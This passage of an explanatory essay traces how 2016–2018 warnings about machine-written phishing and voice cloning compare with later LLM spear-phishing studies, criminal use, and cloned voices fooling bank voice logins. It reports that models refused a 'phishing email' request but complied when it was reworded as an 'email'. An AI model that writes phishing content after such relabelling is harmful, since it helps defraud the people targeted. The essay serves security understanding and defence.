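Seymour and Aqil concluded that spoofing a voice was already fairly easy and would only get easier. Google's progress supported this. It had published the first version of Tacotron in April 2017 and the second in December, and the improvement was obvious from the samples Seymour and Aqil played. Their own clone used the older version.

In June 2018, after Seymour's team had submitted the talk to DEF CON, another Google team made most of their work unnecessary. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) described a system that could imitate a new speaker from a few seconds of audio, with no transcript and no further training. One of its networks was trained on speech from 18,000 people to judge whether two clips came from the same person, the same skill that voice login depends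 on. This network condensed a voice into a list of numbers, much like Apple's speaker vector, and a text-to-speech network used the list to speak in that voice.

Listeners rated the likeness between 3.0 and 3.3 out of 5 for speakers who were not in the training data, while two real recordings of the same person scored between 4.3 and 4.7. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that people could misuse the system for impersonation, and reported that its voices were still easy to distinguish from real ones.

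Seymour told Tom's Guide that faked voices could also be used for phishing by phone or voicemail and for fake political speeches. In the talk, he and Aqil grouped their work with machine-written phishing posts like SNAP_R's. They also played BuzzFeed's video of Barack Obama as a sign of how widespread the technology was becoming. The video was a weak example of synthetic speech because, as Tom's Guide pointed out, the voice was an impression by the actor Jordan Peele.

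Seymour and Aqil advised treating a recognised voice as one weak signal among several. For instance, a user might read out a one-time code instead of typing it, so that an attacker would need both the code and the voice. A secret passphrase helps less because users have to say it aloud. They also considered letting users say anything, but recognising a speaker from unknown words is harder than from a fixed phrase.

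Microsoft's later guidance for its own service, *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition*, is similar. Microsoft writes that it did not intend the service to tell a live speaker from a recording, and recommends voice as a secondary factor where security matters. It also suggests asking users to read a random phrase. This defeats an old recording, but a text-to-speech model can read any phrase, so the check helps against a clone only if the attacker cannot generate the audio in time.

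Seymour and Aqil showed two detectors, a system meant to recognise computer-generated audio and a device that looked for signs of nerve and muscle activity in the speaker. They told the audience to be sceptical of both because they expected an arms race. Later research supported them. The computer scientist Andre Kassis found the existing countermeasures "critically flawed", according to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*

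### The press response

Some of the coverage was blunter than the talk. PC Mag titled its 2018 article *Cracking Voice Authentication for Fun and Profit*. G5 Cybersecurity's *Black Hat 2018*, a summary of a report by the security news site Threatpost, said that voice authentication was "broken" and that the researchers advised against offering it at all. At DEF CON they took the milder position that voice could be kept as an extra check.

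PYMNTS's *Making Voice Biometrics Harder To Hack* (2018) was more sceptical, objecting that the pair had met their goal only by "the world's most generous definition of 'minimal effort.'" The objection is fair, since the work took two specialists a month. But it is less reassuring than it is fair, because the pair spent much of that month working out a method that others could then follow.

PYMNTS also interviewed Brett Beranek of Nuance, a company whose customers held about 300 million voiceprints. Beranek accepted that an attacker with enough time and recordings could spoof a voice, and he too spoke of an arms race. But he argued that people's habits of speech, such as their rhythm and choice of phrases, were harder to copy than the sound of their voices. Nuance also looked for behaviour typical of fraudsters, such as trying to make a call seem urgent. These defences offer much less protection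 when the caller only has to say one fixed sentence than they do in a conversation with a call-centre employee.

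## How the warnings compare with later phishing and voice fraud

Together, the two talks predicted that machines would write effective tailored phishing messages, that criminals would soon use them to do so, and that voice would stop being a safe way to log in. Machines can now write such messages. Criminal use came to light much later than "soon" suggests. Cloned voices have got past voice logins at real banks, though several large banks still offer this way of logging in.

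### Tailored phishing by language models

Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, can write fluent messages on request. This removed the main objection of 2016, that machines wrote badly. Early work on LLM phishing did not test the messages on real people. Hazell (2023), for instance, only used the models to write spear phishing emails and analysed the danger.

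In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did send their phishing emails. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". They learned only afterwards that the emails were phishing and that the researchers had counted their clicks.

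For the two groups that received AI-written emails, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email. The profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. In another 8% the tool found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when Heiding and colleagues asked for an "email".

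The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Group | What they received | Clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted spam mentioning a seminar | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | An invitation to a research project, broad enough to suit many fields | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI alone | An email based on the person's own profile | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with corrections where needed | 14 of 25 | 56% |

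The 2016 tests had no such control group. Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned people from one pool to the four groups, so a more gullible audience is very unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 54%. Even with such small groups, the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They run from about 4% to 29% for the control emails and from 35% to 71% for full automation.

The groups are too small to show that AI equals human experts, since the true difference in click rates could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. In 11 of the experts' 24 emails, the link accidentally displayed differently from how the researchers had intended, and 72% of those recipients clicked. Of the other 13 recipients, 5 clicked, or 38%. If the accident raised the click rate, the experts' intended email did worse than the AI's, but with 13 people this could easily be chance.

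The control group does not isolate the effect of tailoring either, because the spam was both less personal and less convincing than the other emails. The experts' invitation was only loosely tailored but did as well as emails written around each person's own work, much as the journalist's pasted messages had done about as well as SNAP_R's in 2016. Readers did notice the tailoring. About 40% of those in the AI groups who explained their reaction said it had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. But most of the clicks may come from a plausible message on a relevant subject. If so, AI helps most with large, mixed audiences, where no single invitation would suit everyone.

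The volunteers were also easier targets than strangers would be, because they were expecting emails and had told the tool where they worked or studied and in what field. But the models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do at least as well.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated when such an attack would pay. Researching and writing to one person by hand took them about 34 minutes, while the AI cost about four cents an email. If $p$ is the chance of a click, $q$ the chance that a click leads to money, $m$ the payoff and $c$ the cost of each email, the expected profit per email is

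$$pqm - c = 0.538 \times 0.0235 \times \$136 - \$0.09 \approx \$1.63$$

The nine cents cover the model, a share of a web domain, and a minute of labour at the global average wage. At that rate, an attacker would need about 9,900 targets to recover the researchers' estimated $16,120 cost of building the tool. This partly answers the 2017 objection that criminals had no reason to pay for new methods. But $q$ is a median from legitimate online marketing, and nobody knows the criminal equivalent. With the lowest marketing figure, 0.6%, the attacker would need almost 46,000 targets. The calculation also depends on thousands of strangers clicking as readily as the volunteers did.

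LLMs can also help recipients detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of 18 legitimate ones, although 18 is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails that the volunteers received.

The closest modern counterpart to SNAP_R's use of public posts is *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), a study of Instagram. The researchers took up to 20 posts from each of 200 public profiles and had five language models use them to write 17,916 phishing emails, about 90 per person. Each prompt combined one of seven tricks, such as a fake romantic interest, with one kind of personal detail, such as a location or a recent event. Posts beyond the first 10 to 15 added little. The emails usually used only one or two real facts about the person, and the models made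 up the rest. SNAP_R had likewise built its tweets around a single favourite word.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had 70 people rate sample emails for suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5, but sent none of the generated emails to targets. Real phishing emails averaged 4.44, genuine business emails 3.11, and the generated emails slightly lower at 2.75. Because the raters were not the targets, they could judge whether an email looked personal but not whether its details about the target were right.

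The comparison also favours the models because the baseline was mostly ordinary phishing. The researchers selected real emails that were supposedly spear phishing, but by their own scoring only 8.6% were personalised, against 75–92% of the generated ones. The study shows that LLMs can turn public posts into convincing emails at scale, but the evidence that people click on such emails comes from Heiding and colleagues' 51 recipients.

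### Criminal use

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models, in some instances to draft phishing material. This report, a well-documented early case of AI-assisted phishing, came seven and a half years after the SNAP_R talk. Tully's caution has held up better than the 2017 Black Hat poll, though the delay before actual use may have been shorter, because reports lag behind use.

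Official assessments now treat the practice as established. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that attackers already used AI for reconnaissance and social engineering, according to ISMS.online's summary of its assessment of the threat up to 2027. The NCSC expected more attacks but few new kinds. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

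Companies describe the same trend with less evidence. Sophos (2026), which sells security products, reports that AI is making scams cheaper and more convincing across languages. One of its examples is a British victim who lost hundreds of thousands of pounds to a fake AI investment platform, but that scam used AI as a selling point, and the case does not show that a model wrote the messages. In Schwab's *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (2026), a fraud manager at the broker says that fraud now "feels more personal" and includes real information about the customer. This is close to what Seymour and Tully predicted, although a person could have written the messages she describes.

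In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The agency found that AI had made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The finding concerns hacking in general, mainly programs that search computer systems for flaws and break in, so it is limited evidence about phishing. It does fit Seymour and Tully's expectation that automation would lower the cost of a familiar attack.

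It also bears on the dispute about releasing SNAP_R's code. The NCSC named six tools, most prominently Artex, and described them as software for authorised security testing that attackers had taken over. ZeroFOX had also presented SNAP_R as a testing tool, but it is not one of the six, and none of these accounts of AI-assisted crime mentions it. This is only weak evidence that criminals did not use SNAP_R, since a victim could not recognise the program from a tweet. Still, a criminal today would have little reason to use it when an ordinary language model writes better and needs no training. Seymour and Tully foresaw that criminals would use AI in this way, but the record contains no evidence that they caused it.

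### Cloned voices and bank logins

Seymour and Aqil never tried their cloned voices on a bank, but journalists did in 2023. According to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*, reporters from The Wall Street Journal and Vice each fooled their own bank's voice check with synthetic speech. Sherrod Brown, then chairman of the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to six large banks to ask what they were doing about it. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, report that security testers have also beaten working bank systems with easily available cloning tools. The broad claim of 2018 has therefore proved right for at least some banks.

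These demonstrations did not include success rates, but Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured some in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person, and tested the clones against a speaker recognition model set to accept only one stranger in 10,000. The model accepted 43% of the clones from the weakest program and 83% from the strongest.

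The bank could not easily fix this by raising the threshold. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Judging by the acceptance rates, the threshold seems to have been a little under 0.6, so a much higher one would lock out some real customers.

Hong and colleagues describe their target as commercial, but they tested a research model they had trained themselves, on clean recordings and without the other checks a bank might add. Their figures show how much easier the work has become since 2018, though not the odds of robbing a particular bank. Two specialists needed a month in 2018, while Hong and colleagues report that a single consumer graphics card can train the required models in under two hours.

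They also tested software that looks for signs of synthetic speech. When tuned to miss synthetic speech and wrongly flag real speech at the same rate, the best detector had an error rate of 0.83% on the cloning programs it had trained on and 24.84% on eight unfamiliar systems. Seymour and Aqil had expected an arms race, and these results suggest that an attacker could evade this detector more often by switching to a program it hadn't trained on.

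In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections*. Several financial firms were still doing it in 2026. Schwab let customers access their accounts by speaking a set phrase. Chase offered voice verification to most customers, with security questions as an alternative, according to its *Security as unique as your voice*. Fidelity assured customers that nobody could duplicate their voiceprint, meaning the encrypted file it stores, which may be true, but an attacker with a cloned voice does not need that file.

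In early 2026 a customer of first direct, a British bank owned by HSBC, complained to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service after the bank's system rejected his real voice, probably because of a poor phone line. The ombudsman ruled in *DRN-5929733* that relying on voice was fair, accepting the old reasoning that a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". The tests since 2023 contradict the part about imitation.

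Banks have an argument for keeping voice checks. HSBC UK (2021) reported that attempted telephone fraud had halved in a year and that its voice system, with 2.8 million active users, had prevented £249 million in losses. These are the bank's own figures, from before cloning was so cheap, and other causes may have contributed to the fall. But the usual alternative is personal questions, whose answers criminals can steal or guess. Even if a determined attacker can beat a voice check, it may still stop more fraud than those questions do, especially if the attacker must clone each customer's voice separately.

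Abandoning voice would also disadvantage some people. In interviews for *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks in US government services, several blind and low-vision people said they relied on the telephone because image-based checks were inaccessible to them.

Seymour and Aqil advised treating a voice as one weak signal among several, which avoids most of this dilemma. Wells Fargo told KQED that it already worked this way and that a voice alone would not open an account. American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes* describes Chase adding passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, and working on defences against fake voices on incoming calls.

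Amazon went further and withdrew its voice authentication service for call centres in May 2026, but this is poor evidence for the warning. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the consultant Simon Marchand attributes the withdrawal to Amazon's lack of expertise and investment. The 2018 talk probably had little influence on the spread of voice cloning, since Google's researchers had already published a quicker method and companies later sold cloning as an ordinary service.

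### Cloned voices and people

Most of the documented losses come from a kind of fraud that the 2018 talk did not test, in which a cloned voice deceives a person. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer. This appears to be the early 2024 fraud against the engineering company Arup, in which the impostors also appeared on video, so the voice was only part of the deception.

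Families lose smaller sums. PCBB's *Voice Clones and Bank Fraud* (2026) describes a Los Angeles man who paid $25,000 after hearing what seemed to be his son pleading for bail money. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* described a neighbour who lost $15,000 to a fake family emergency. These stories are weaker evidence about cloning than a measured test, because a frightened parent can mistake an ordinary impostor for their son.

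Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a company that sells fraud detection, write that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024. They treat impersonation and account break-ins as separate threats, but the twentyfold figure does not distinguish between them, and the only case for which they give a sum is the $25 million transfer. They acknowledge that many banks still regard deepfake voice fraud as an emerging threat. None of these sources documents a theft in which a voice clone alone got through a bank's automated login.

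A bank can require a passkey or one-time code before it moves money, but a parent who answers the phone can judge the caller only by voice. The participant whose neighbour lost $15,000 said her own family had since agreed on code words for emergencies.
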